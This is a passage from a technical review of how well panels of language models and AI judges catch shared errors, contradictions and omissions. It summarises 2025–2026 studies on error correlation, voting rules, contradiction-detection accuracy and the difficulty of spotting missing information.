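The 60% figure comes from 71 models and 14,042 questions. Kim and colleagues also analysed 349 models on a harder test, where most questions had ten options. When two models were both wrong on that test, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

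Several 2026 papers report the correlation *r* from the formula. Chen tested up to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, mostly on questions that a program can grade. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. (The "judges" here are voters, and no model compares their answers.) *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates.

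| Task | Average correlation between different models' errors | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 0.25 | Chen |
| Programming problems | 0.27 | Chen |
| Competition mathematics | 0.53 | Chen |
| Relations between sentences, three data sets | 0.33 to 0.39 | Kohli |
| Rough numerical estimates, four data sets | 0.37 to 0.60 | *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* |
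| Forecasts | 0.77 | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* |

The forecasting figure is probably high because every sensible forecaster, whether human or model, misses in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters but takes it from earlier research, so the questions may not be comparable.

Kohli calculates that a panel of *k* models with average error correlation *r* carries about as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k*−1)*r*) independent models. At a correlation of 0.39, nine models are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones and three models to about 1.7. No panel with that correlation, however large, could be equivalent to more than 2.6.

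All nine models gave the same label on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. A label counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, and a third of the items came from the group on which people disagreed most, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

Newer models also share mistakes about plain facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash whether statements about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers were correct. The two models accepted the same false statement 1.4 to 3.3 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The ratio was highest for share prices, although both models accepted only 3% of the false statements there, compared with 40% for lottery numbers.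 The ratio alone therefore doesn't show how often two models will agree on a wrong answer.

Outdated information is one likely cause. Davidson and colleagues also asked about the weekly Billboard song chart. Both models were worse at rejecting a song that had previously held the same position than at rejecting another song from the top of the chart. Training on a new fact doesn't necessarily stop a model from accepting the old one, so two models can easily agree on something that used to be true.

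Chen found that all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. When 79 science questions came with answer options, at least one model got each question right, but without the options every model missed the same ten. Research questions don't come with options, so panels may be wrong together more often than multiple-choice tests suggest. Chen's count includes problems on which the models gave different wrong answers, so panels may agree on a wrong answer less often than they fail together.

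### Shared habits or hard questions

Some of this correlation may exist only because some questions are harder than others. Two unrelated models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will have correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two sets of multiple-choice results that Kim and colleagues had used, allowing for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

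But Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same misconception, the question simply looks hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed unrelated, but the correlation between them reappeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that no single baseline is right and recommend reporting results under several.

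Kohli avoided this problem by using disagreement among people to measure difficulty. This measure explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel and independent voters, though what divides people isn't always hard for models.

The cause of a shared mistake doesn't affect how far a reader should trust an agreement, because the answer is wrong either way. It matters when choosing the panel, because a different mix of models can help with mistakes that come from similar training but may do little for a question that is too hard for all of them.

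### Whether stronger models err more alike

Both large studies from 2025 found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. On the four-option questions in Kim and colleagues' data, the rate at which two models' wrong answers matched was about 2 points higher when the models had the same developer, and 5 to 6 points higher with each one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. (Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions.) The 2026 measurements fit this trend, since current models clearly still share mistakes, but they don't test it.

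A faulty answer key could produce the same pattern, because good models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong. The numerical estimates study's audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possible errors in the key, and removing them changed the models' average error per item by only about 5%. A faulty key is therefore unlikely to be the main cause there, though the check covers only small models on one kind of task.

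Agreement between stronger models can be more reliable even when their mistakes are more similar, because they make fewer mistakes. In the last row of the first table, two models with correlated errors and an accuracy of 0.9 each are right in 96% of the cases where they agree, a higher rate than for two independent models with an accuracy of 0.7 each.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of open models check the same true-or-false claims, and took each model's verdict either from its output or from its internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 13.3% using outputs and 9.1% using internal activity. The drop came from the greater accuracy of the internal readings, since their errors were just as correlated.

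### Choosing models that differ

Using models from different families does little to stop both from accepting the same false claim. With one method of reading models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% for individual pairs, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether the two models come from different families.

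A better guide may be how differently two models write. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They ran pairs of answers through a file compressor, because two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. They then compared the results with those for shuffled versions of the same texts to remove the effects of length and choice of characters.

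Pairs of models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks in the study, though the association was modest. Once the researchers held this measure fixed, differences in what the answers meant did not predict fewer shared wrong answers. Five-model panels chosen with the measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than other equally capable panels. An operator can calculate the measure without an answer key, but the benchmarks all had short, fixed answers.

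Agreement between repeated runs of one model deserves the least trust, since Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between the failures of such runs. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to the same question, including sets from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. On difficult science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched in 77% of the sets, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall but reached that level of agreement less often, and when it did, the majority answer was wrong 36% of the time.

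Agreement was a better sign of correctness on mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. That fits the formula, because wrong answers are less likely to match when there are more possible answers.

### Counting rules that allow for correlation

A better counting rule might correct for votes that partly repeat others. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) begins with a rule for models of known accuracy. On a question with *K* options, a model with accuracy *x* gets a weight of ln((*K*−1)*x*/(1−*x*)). On a yes-or-no question, a model that is right 90% of the time gets 2.2 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so it takes six of the weaker models to outvote the better one. No other rule does better if the models' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed. The weights therefore correct for unequal accuracy but not for correlation.

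Surprising popularity, a rule designed for human crowds, picks the answer that gets more votes than expected. To apply it to models, Ai and colleagues calculate the expected vote from how the models' answers correlated on other questions. They show that the rule has no advantage over a plain majority vote in this setting. The rule is meant to correct a bias in what crowds commonly believe, and they argue that this bias is much weaker in language models.

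Ai and colleagues' own rule, inverse surprising popularity, uses the same kind of information in a counterfactual form and amplifies the bias in the predictions in a controlled way. It doesn't need to be given the correct answers, only many questions that all the models have answered. They prove that it has an advantage over majority voting when the models' errors are independent, and also in a more general setting. Their rules also beat majority voting on two standard benchmarks and a set of maternal health data.

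Kohli's results are less encouraging. Neither weighting models by accuracy nor an older method that estimates each voter's error rates closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even with access to the correct answers. Kohli did not test inverse surprising popularity, and a rule can beat majority voting while leaving most of that gap open.

No rule can determine from answers alone whether two models often match because both are right or because they share a misconception. If every model gives the same wrong answer, no weighting of the votes can correct it. The rules also need a fixed set of options and a long record of earlier questions, and a judge comparing three research reports has neither.

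### What a judge can add

A judge can read the reasoning behind each answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, which splits several solutions into steps, merges the steps they share and finds the points where they diverge. A model then compares the next few steps on each branch. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, AgentAuditor chose the right answer 65% of the time, while a majority vote necessarily gets all of these problems wrong. Across all the problems in the main tests, AgentAuditor beat voting by about three percentage points.

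An ordinary judge that compared whole solutions did slightly worse than the vote in three of the four systems tested, so adding a judge doesn't always improve on counting votes. Yang and colleagues trained their judge to resist the majority, because an ordinary model may side with the more popular answer even when the reasoning behind it is weaker. All these tests used small models. The method also has nothing to compare when every solution contains the same wrong step.

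In the library example, a judge could notice that all three models relied on the foundation stone and question whether its date is the opening date. If all three cited the same website, the judge could count them as one source. The judge can do this only if the answers include their reasons and sources. If the panel returns only "1904", the judge has no more information than a vote would use.

OpenRouter is right to describe consensus as "higher-confidence", and Standard Council is also right to warn its analyst that agreement is not proof. With the realistic figures in the third row of the first table, an answer the models agree on is right 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a single model's answer, but about one in six is still wrong.

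The two systems differ in what the judge can do about that sixth. OpenRouter's judge can search the web and might find the council's minutes, but the description gives it little reason to check a date that nobody disputes. Standard Council's analyst has the warning but cannot search the web. It can lower the claim's confidence or check the claim against its own memory, which may contain the same mistake.

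Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that needs neither a search nor an answer key. Each model judges a claim and, separately, its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models accept both statements, they share a mistake. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and this check alone could prove that at least 11% were. It can't catch two models that both accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as those of two models that are right.

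## Contradiction: finding real conflicts and settling them

When two panel answers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, so the judge knows where to look for a mistake. But many apparent conflicts turn out not to be real once the judge compares what each claim is about.

### What counts as a contradiction

Two claims contradict each other if they cannot both be true of the same thing, at the same time and under the same definition. Panel answers also contain advice, which needs a slightly different test. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides one for workplace rules, which contradict each other if some situation falls under both and no single course of action satisfies both. For example, two rules conflict if they give different officials the final say over the same request. A leave policy for faculty doesn't conflict with a stricter one for temporary staff, because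 no employee falls under both.

Claims about different years often look like contradictions. *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (2025) describes two answers about hepatitis C. One relied on a source about modern drugs, which can cure the disease, and the other on a source about older treatments, which only partly worked.

Claims about different populations cause the same problem. Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues (2026), in *BioDivergence*, give the example of a laboratory cut-off for resistance to the antibiotic colistin. One claim is that it works in Greek intensive care units, and another is that it misclassified 30% of resistant samples in a Thai study. Both can be right, because the places, strains and laboratory methods differ.

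Documents can also conflict because they define terms differently. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one document names the University of Phoenix as the largest university in the United States and others name the University of Central Florida. The first document's figure includes online students, while the figures in some of the others include only in-person students.

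Some answers differ only in emphasis. In one pair from *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level*, one answer calls an attack possible and urges preparation, while the other calls it unlikely, and both can be true.

Other disagreements are about values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compared what podcast guests said about AI. One guest, Kuyda, pointed to measured reductions in loneliness. Another, Huberman, did not dispute the figures but questioned whether relief from an artificial partner is the good that people want, which more data would not settle.

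Finally, a range and a single figure conflict only if the figure lies outside the range. If one answer puts the cost of a bridge at €40–50 million and another at €46 million, the second is just more precise. Even €52 million might not conflict if the range covers only the likely costs.

Claims that only appear to conflict are common. Koçak and colleagues had language models check whether one person could hold both an optimistic and a pessimistic conclusion about AI. The models found a real conflict in 82% of the pairs about existential risk, 37% of those about jobs and 26% of those about human relationships. Hossain and colleagues searched biomedical abstracts for pairs of claims that seemed to disagree. In one test set of 2,500 pairs, a small language model labelled only seven as direct contradictions. Another model relabelled a sample and found direct contradictions substantially more often,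 so seven may be too low.

### How well models detect contradictions

Precision is the share of reported conflicts that are real, and recall is the share of real conflicts that the model reports. F1 combines the two into one score, which is high only if both are high.

Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to check new documents against a stored collection before admitting them. They tested it on FEVER, which pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and SICK, which consists of pairs of short sentences.

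| What the model compared | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, 1,050 pairs | 79.4% | 83.1% | 81.2% |
| SICK, 1,050 pairs | 95.5% | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| A Wikipedia passage and one claim | 92.1% | 85.3% | 88.6% |
| A Wikipedia passage and six claims | 81.9% | 84.3% | 83.1% |
| Passages from PDF documents, 617 pairs | 95.1% | 78.7% | 86.1% |
| Real contradictions between Wikipedia passages, 190 pairs | – | 67.4% | – |

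In the third and fourth rows, half of the pairs contained one contradiction. The model found it about as often among five consistent claims as when it appeared alone. Precision fell because of false alarms in the other half, where nothing conflicted. These rose from 22 in 300 with one claim to 56 in 300 with six, since every extra claim is another chance to see a conflict that isn't there.

Precision would be much lower if real conflicts were rarer. If one pair in ten contained a conflict instead of one in two, the error rates in the fourth row would give a precision of about 33%, so about two in three reported conflicts would be false.

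The model's stated confidence didn't help filter out the false conflicts. On FEVER and SICK, the model gave every conflict it reported a confidence between 0.85 and 0.99, so the system's threshold of 0.40 never changed a verdict.

A stricter prompt didn't help either. Zahweh and colleagues wrote a second version that counted two claims as contradictory only if they gave mutually exclusive values for the same attribute of the same entity in the same period. This is close to the textbook definition of a contradiction, but the model still flagged 49% of the neutral pairs in SICK. Its recall fell from 86.3% with one claim to 52.0% with six, because the format limited it to a single pair of claims. A judge that uses such a definition should therefore apply it to each pair separately.

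When two PDF passages differed only in one name or number, the model often detected the difference but treated it as immaterial, which is worrying for anyone comparing figures. It found 75% of the explicit Wikipedia contradictions and 54% of those that required some reasoning.

Newer models do better on a similar task. ConflictScore takes one claim at a time and labels each document as supporting, contradictory or irrelevant. A claim has conflicting evidence if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, this method had 98.0% precision, 90.1% recall and an F1 of 93.9% on 2,293 examples. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to wrong or outdated labels in the data. Another 11 involved documents that contradicted themselves.

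Those tests give the model the texts to compare. Sami and colleagues studied the harder case, in which a system must first find the conflicting pairs in a large collection. Their system selects likely pairs of rules and then checks each pair with its surrounding text. In a set of 100 local-government policies, adding the surrounding text reduced GPT-5.1's false alarms from 29 to 5, mostly because a nearby sentence contained an exception or limited the rule to one group. The model also found fewer real conflicts, 76 out of 100 instead of 81.

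Most of the remaining misses occurred because GPT-5.1 treated the two rules as covering different situations. A judge told to watch for lookalikes may therefore dismiss a real conflict. Searching can make this worse. When Sami and colleagues gave the checking model search tools, its best F1 on the same policies fell from 0.84 to 0.69. They suggest that the extra material led the model to dismiss conflicts for unrelated reasons.

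Models produced many more false alarms when they read a whole document at once. Sami and colleagues asked two models to list every contradiction within a policy. The models found over 90% of them, but more than 86% of what they listed was wrong.

*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 891 documents averaging about 38 sentences each. Roughly half the documents contained one inserted contradiction. GPT-4o recognized 76% of the contradictory documents but also flagged 40% of the consistent ones. It both reported a problem and quoted the sentence responsible in only 54% of the contradictory documents. Asking it to review its own answer reduced false alarms to 14% of the consistent documents, but also reduced the share of contradictory documents it recognized to 67%.

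### What these tests can say about a panel's judge

Comparing research reports is harder for a judge than most of these tests. The answers in Standard Council often run to several thousand words, and the judge has to work out which sentences to compare. If each of three answers makes 100 claims, checking every claim against each of the other two answers takes 600 comparisons. OpenRouter's judge and Standard Council's analyst instead read all the answers together. Liu and colleagues warn that models that read all the documents at once often merge or overlook contradictory details.

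Wording also matters, because researchers usually create test conflicts by changing a sentence, while conflicting claims in independently written panel answers may share few words. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which tests AI peer reviewers, cautions that inserted contradictions may not resemble genuine mistakes. The 67.4% recall on real Wikipedia contradictions is therefore more relevant to a panel than the 95.0% F1 on SICK. In the local-government policies, the models found 82 to 94% of conflicts within one document but only 55 to 59% of those between documents.

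These results probably understate what a current judge can do, because the leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. But none of the tests scored the list of contradictions that a panel's judge writes, so the judge's error rate on long answers is still unknown.

### Ways to settle a conflict

When the judge finds a real conflict, it can pick the side with the stronger reasons, look up evidence, state the condition under which each claim holds, or report the conflict as unresolved. The best choice depends on what the answers disagree about. Koçak and colleagues divide disagreements into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Data can settle a disputed fact, and a test may settle a disputed cause. If the dispute is about a definition, the judge only needs to say what each side means. A dispute about values is for the reader to settle, though the judge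 can describe the choice.

Looking up evidence helps if the judge can weigh what it finds. Liu and colleagues had models answer two-option questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark using ten documents from a Google search. Each model then checked its answer against each document, received a list of the conflicts and answered again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 84.9% to 89.0%. It scored 86.8% when it was told to weigh the evidence but not given the list of conflicts. Three other models gained one to two and a half points in total.

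On the questions where Gemini's check found a conflict, the second attempt corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and made 5 of 171 right answers wrong. In one case, a model had correctly answered that Singapore bans only importing and selling chewing gum, but it changed its answer because several authoritative-looking documents described chewing gum as illegal too. A judge that searches can therefore end up taking a majority vote of web pages instead of models.

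When two claims only appear to conflict, stating the conditions under which each holds keeps useful information from both answers. But the judge must know why the claims differ, which is harder than noticing that they do. Hossain and colleagues trained a model to name the main reason for a difference, choosing from 13 categories such as population, period and study design. It was right 56.1% of the time, while always guessing the most common reason would have scored 55.2%. Both this model and the one that wrote the labels were small, so this is weak evidence about current judges. Still, a fluent explanation that two studies "probably used different definitions" may be a guess, so the judge should check it against the answers.

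A person can settle an unresolved conflict. Zahweh and colleagues built a system that keeps a conflicting passage out of the collection until the user has seen both versions and the model's reasoning. The user can keep either version, keep both and label the disagreement, or write a replacement. In a test with a simulated user who always chose correctly, passages with a false detail reached the answering model on 18% of the affected questions, compared with 85% without the check. The gain in correct answers was too small to distinguish from chance.

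When the conflict was left to the answering model, it rarely repeated the false detail. But in one setup it declined to answer 42.5% of the affected questions, up from 32.0% when it saw only the original documents.

It's also hard to make a model report a conflict just by telling it to. Liu and colleagues asked three models to write short reports from documents that disagreed. With no special instructions, 51.3% of the claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's reports were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. With detailed rules about hedging and naming sources, the share was 50.2%. The measure may miss some improvement, because a sentence such as "one study found a benefit" can count as one-sided even if the next sentence reports the opposite.

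### Auditing the point where answers diverge

AgentAuditor, the system from Yang and colleagues, compares solutions where they diverge, so the judge has a smaller question to settle. In the battery example, the judge would only have to decide whether to divide by the inverter's limit or by the load.

To find these forks, AgentAuditor converts each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and merges steps whose numbers are similar enough. The judge receives the steps before the fork, the next few steps on each branch, and which models took each branch. It checks the facts, arithmetic and logic, whether each branch meets the conditions in the question, and whether it contains unsupported assumptions or unnecessary steps. Then it picks a branch and moves on to the next fork. An early mistake by the judge could discard the right solution, so the system can keep several branches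 open until the end.

In a word problem about pizza, the majority was wrong. The judge rejected one branch because it mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes, and another because it counted Kate without basis in the question. Both mistakes were easy to miss in a complete solution.

The table separates questions the majority got right from those only a minority got right. The plain judge compares whole solutions. The "fresh solution" row shows results for a model that reads the solutions and then solves the problem itself.

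| Method | School maths, majority right | School maths, minority right | Competition maths, majority right | Competition maths, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Plain judge | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| Fresh solution | 76.9% | 34.7% | 75.0% | 3.6% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

Any judge that can overrule the majority will sometimes do so wrongly, which is how a plain judge can do worse than a vote even though it reads the reasoning. On school maths, the plain judge got wrong 10.4% of the questions that a vote would have got right, and got right only 6.7% of those that a vote would have got wrong. Among questions with at least one correct solution, it would beat voting only if the minority were right on more than 61%. For AgentAuditor, that threshold is 4%.

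AgentAuditor also used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for the plain judge, because its judge reads only short extracts. Part of its accuracy may come from its training to resist the majority. The training used forks with one correct and one incorrect branch, and varied how many models supported each.

This method works for only some conflicts between research reports. If two cost estimates start from the same quantities but use different exchange rates, the judge can examine that step. But when two reports only state different dates, the judge has no steps to compare and must look for evidence or leave the conflict unresolved.

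### Two conflicts in Standard Council

Wu and colleagues traced two DRACO questions through Standard Council. Its analyst can't search, so it has to settle conflicts using the answers and its own knowledge. The grader scored each criterion from 0 to 4.

| Question | Criterion | GPT | Gemini | Claude | Standard Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand steel | Employment figures | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
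| New Zealand steel | Tariff structure | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| New Zealand steel | Stadium opening year | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| New Zealand steel | Method for estimating missing data | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Balkan insurance | Past claims to request from insurers | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Balkan insurance | Whether the budget is enough | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Balkan insurance | Ranking of insurers | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The first is the New Zealand steel question, in which the analyst had the writer present GPT's employment table as a rough range. According to Claude's answer, steel tonnage had no official series but could be estimated from other data. The final answer also used this approach, recommending industry surveys, imports and project disclosures as cross-checks.

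The combined answer scored 88.1, while the three panel answers scored 81.7, 58.9 and 67.6. On the employment criterion, the combined answer scored 3 and GPT scored 4, so the overall gain came from combining strengths across criteria. This example covers only one question, with one answer from each system, and the warning about the figures can't explain the whole increase. But it shows a judge keeping a disputed estimate useful without presenting it as settled.

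The second question was about insurance for investigative journalism in the Balkans, with a budget of €15,000. The analyst excluded "Any ranking of Hiscox/Chubb as 'best' without a wording comparison," and the final answer instead gave conditional advice on choosing a policy. The final answer scored 57.4, and the panel's answers scored 57.5, 61.0 and 65.8.

The missing ranking can't explain the whole result, because Claude also scored 1 for its ranking and still had the best answer overall. The other two criteria in the table suggest different causes. On past claims, the analyst's list of items to request reached the final answer almost intact. The grader gave the answer a 2 because the rubric called for the user to request case studies under a nondisclosure agreement. That score seems to reflect a strict rubric more than a bad decision by the analyst.

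The pipeline more likely made a mistake on the budget. The grader gave Gemini and Claude full marks but lowered the combined answer's score for its repeated doubts about whether €15,000 would pay for full cover. Those doubts may have been justified, since a high score doesn't prove that the other answers were correct. But a user with a fixed budget needs at least an estimate and the assumptions behind it.

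The analyst was right to refuse to call one insurer the best without comparing the policies, but the rubric's requirement for a ranking was also reasonable. As *DRACO* points out, most real research tasks require judgment. A researcher with web access could have looked up the policy wordings, but Wu and colleagues ran the test without search. The low score therefore reflects a mismatch between the rubric and the test conditions and doesn't show that the analyst misjudged the evidence. A provisional ranking, with its reasons and the policy terms that could change it, might have satisfied both the rubric and the analyst's concern.

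## Omission: points made by one model and points made by none

When an answer leaves something out, the judge has to notice the gap without having two claims to compare, as it would if two answers contradicted each other.

### Three kinds of omission

In the heat-pump example, some of the answers included the government grant (partial coverage), only one included the warning about noise limits (a unique point) and none included the capacity of the house's wiring (a blind spot). A judge can find the first two omissions by comparing the answers, but finding the third requires knowledge of what full advice on a heat pump contains.

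The answer that leaves out the grant doesn't deny that the grant exists unless it says that a lower tax rate is the only financial help available. In that case, the judge should report a contradiction.

*ClosureBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell these cases apart. It gives them incomplete records and a rule about what absence from the record means, then changes only the rule. Models usually adapted when the rule changed from "absent means unknown" to "absent means false". They did worse when the rule was that only some parts of the record were complete. They tended to answer "unknown" even when the relevant part was complete and the correct answer was "false". A judge with the same tendency would interpret ordinary silence correctly but miss the contradiction about the tax rate.

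### What Standard Council kept and lost

Wu and colleagues counted how many points of each kind reached Standard Council's final answers. They used the 3,519 DRACO criteria that describe something a good answer should contain, and counted a criterion as met if the grader gave it at least 3 out of 4. They then grouped the criteria by how many of the three panel answers met them:

| Panel answers that met the criterion | Number of criteria | Also met by Standard Council | Also met by direct fusion |
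|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1,585 | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Two | 582 | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One | 419 | 51.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 933 | 2.3% | 2.4% |

One of the three panel answers picked at random would, on average, meet two thirds of the criteria in the second row and one third of those in the third. Standard Council did better, but still lost almost half of the points that only one model made.

A claim that only one model makes may be false, so leaving it out can be right, but most of the losses here are probably real because these criteria describe content that the experts who wrote the rubrics wanted. Some will be grading noise. If the grader gave one panel answer a 3 and the other two a 2 for similar text, the criterion counts as unique, and the final answer could easily get a 2 for the same text. Wording can have the same effect, as it did with the criterion on past claims in the question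 about insurance for journalists. When Wu and colleagues counted only full marks, the share of unique points kept was 54.9%, so the pattern doesn't depend on the cut-off.

Direct fusion kept fewer of the panel members' points. Some of its answers may have come from a different version of Grok, so the earlier doubt about its scores applies here too.

Standard Council failed far more criteria that no panel answer had met than criteria that only one had met. Its final answers failed 1,214 of the 3,519 criteria. No panel answer had met 912 of these, while exactly one had met 205, two had met 83 and all three had met 14. A synthesizer that kept every good point from the panel would therefore have removed only a quarter of the failures.

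The pipeline had little chance of filling those gaps. The analyst was told to list what the task required and to keep "useful unique contributions", but was not asked to identify what the whole panel had missed. The writer was told not to invent material to fill gaps, and no model could search. The 2.3% therefore doesn't show that a list of blind spots fails to help. Direct fusion, which had no analyst, filled about the same share.

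Some blind spots are overlooked topics, and others are facts that none of the models had. A judge can name the wiring from general knowledge, and the synthesizer can then add a sentence about it. But if the rubric requires an employment figure for a particular year, somebody still has to look it up after the judge names the gap. The coverage rates don't separate the two kinds. OpenRouter's judge lists blind spots and can search, so it could help with both, but the tests of Fusion described earlier report scores, not how many gaps it filled.

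### Why a gap is hard to see

Models can have trouble finding missing text even when they have the original for comparison. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, then gave models both versions and asked which lines were missing. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2%.

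The models found extra lines much more easily than missing ones. When the researchers inserted sentences from Harry Potter, three models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. When lines were removed instead, the same three scored 30 to 74% on poems and 29 to 36% on code. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so omissions may be especially hard to catch in a good answer with only one or two gaps.

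Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to find the parts of a text that matter for its next word. Attention matches against text that is present, so a missing line gives it nothing to match. In support of this, scores rose by 35.7% on average when the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing. A judge can't use this remedy, because placing the markers requires already knowing where the gaps are.

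Newer models have solved part of this benchmark. The AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still has 2025 models at the top of its ranking. But *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on making machine-learning tests easier to repeat, includes a rerun with a model labelled Claude 4 Sonnet. The model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences, so comparing two nearly identical texts is no longer a general weakness. On code changes, though, it scored only 23.4% or 44.7%, depending on how the researchers set up the rerun.

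This task resembles finding partial coverage and unique points, because the judge has another text that contains the missing item. It is easier in one way, since the remaining lines are identical in both versions, while panel answers word the same point differently. For a blind spot, the judge has no text that contains the missing point.

No reviewer, human or machine, can be sure that a list is complete without an original to compare it with. Suppose an answer lists two grants, and the reviewer can check perfectly whether any grant it names is real. Checking those two gives the same results whether or not a third exists. Unless the reviewer knows how many grants there are, it can detect an omission only by naming the third grant itself, which the writer of the list failed to do. If it knows there are three, it can tell that one is missing, but it still has to find out which one.

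Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, make this argument formally and also measure how reviewers do in practice. They took 240 answer keys, each listing the words that can express a given meaning. In one version of each key they added two wrong words, and in another they removed two right ones. They then asked models from the Qwen2.5 family to correct the keys:

| Reviewer | Planted extras caught | Planted gaps filled | Additions per correct key |
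|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| 14 billion parameters | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| 72 billion parameters | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The largest model filled more gaps, but it also added more than five words to keys that needed none. Some of those words may have been real synonyms missing from the reference dictionary, so the last column may exaggerate the problem.

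To rule this out, Chen and colleagues repeated the test on lists with an exact answer. The reviewer saw 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and corrected a list of the words that fit. GPT-5.1 filled 63.6% of the planted gaps, but it also added words to 54.4% of the lists that were already correct. That difference of about 9 points could not be distinguished from zero. For planted extras, the difference was a clear 30 points. A judge's list of blind spots is therefore little evidence of real omissions until someone has counted how many the judge reports for a complete answer.

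Reasoning may help with some gaps. When GPT-5.1 could reason before listing the words that fit a rule, its F1 rose from 67% to 98%, presumably because it could check each word against the rule. This gain may not carry over to research questions, which don't come with a rule that generates everything the answer needs.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

A doctor's note is more like a research report than a word list is, because it restates its source in new words. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examines notes that AI products write from recorded consultations. Clinics often use another model, here called a checker, to compare the note with the transcript and flag problems.

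The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with a complete note and a copy in which one fact was removed, added or changed. They then tested eight checkers that differed in whether they looked only for unsupported claims or also for missing information, whether they gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether they ran once or eight times.

One measure was how often a checker gave the flawed note a worse result than its complete counterpart. Ties counted as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The eight checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 when facts were added or changed, but 0.50 to 0.63 when facts were missing.

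In practice, a checker has only one note and no complete version to compare it with. The best checker that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the complete ones. Two of the yes-or-no checkers flagged 40 to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the complete ones. Asking about missing information made them report more problems in both kinds of note without making them much better at finding real ones. Repeating the check, rewording the instructions and having a program optimize the prompt didn't solve the problem.

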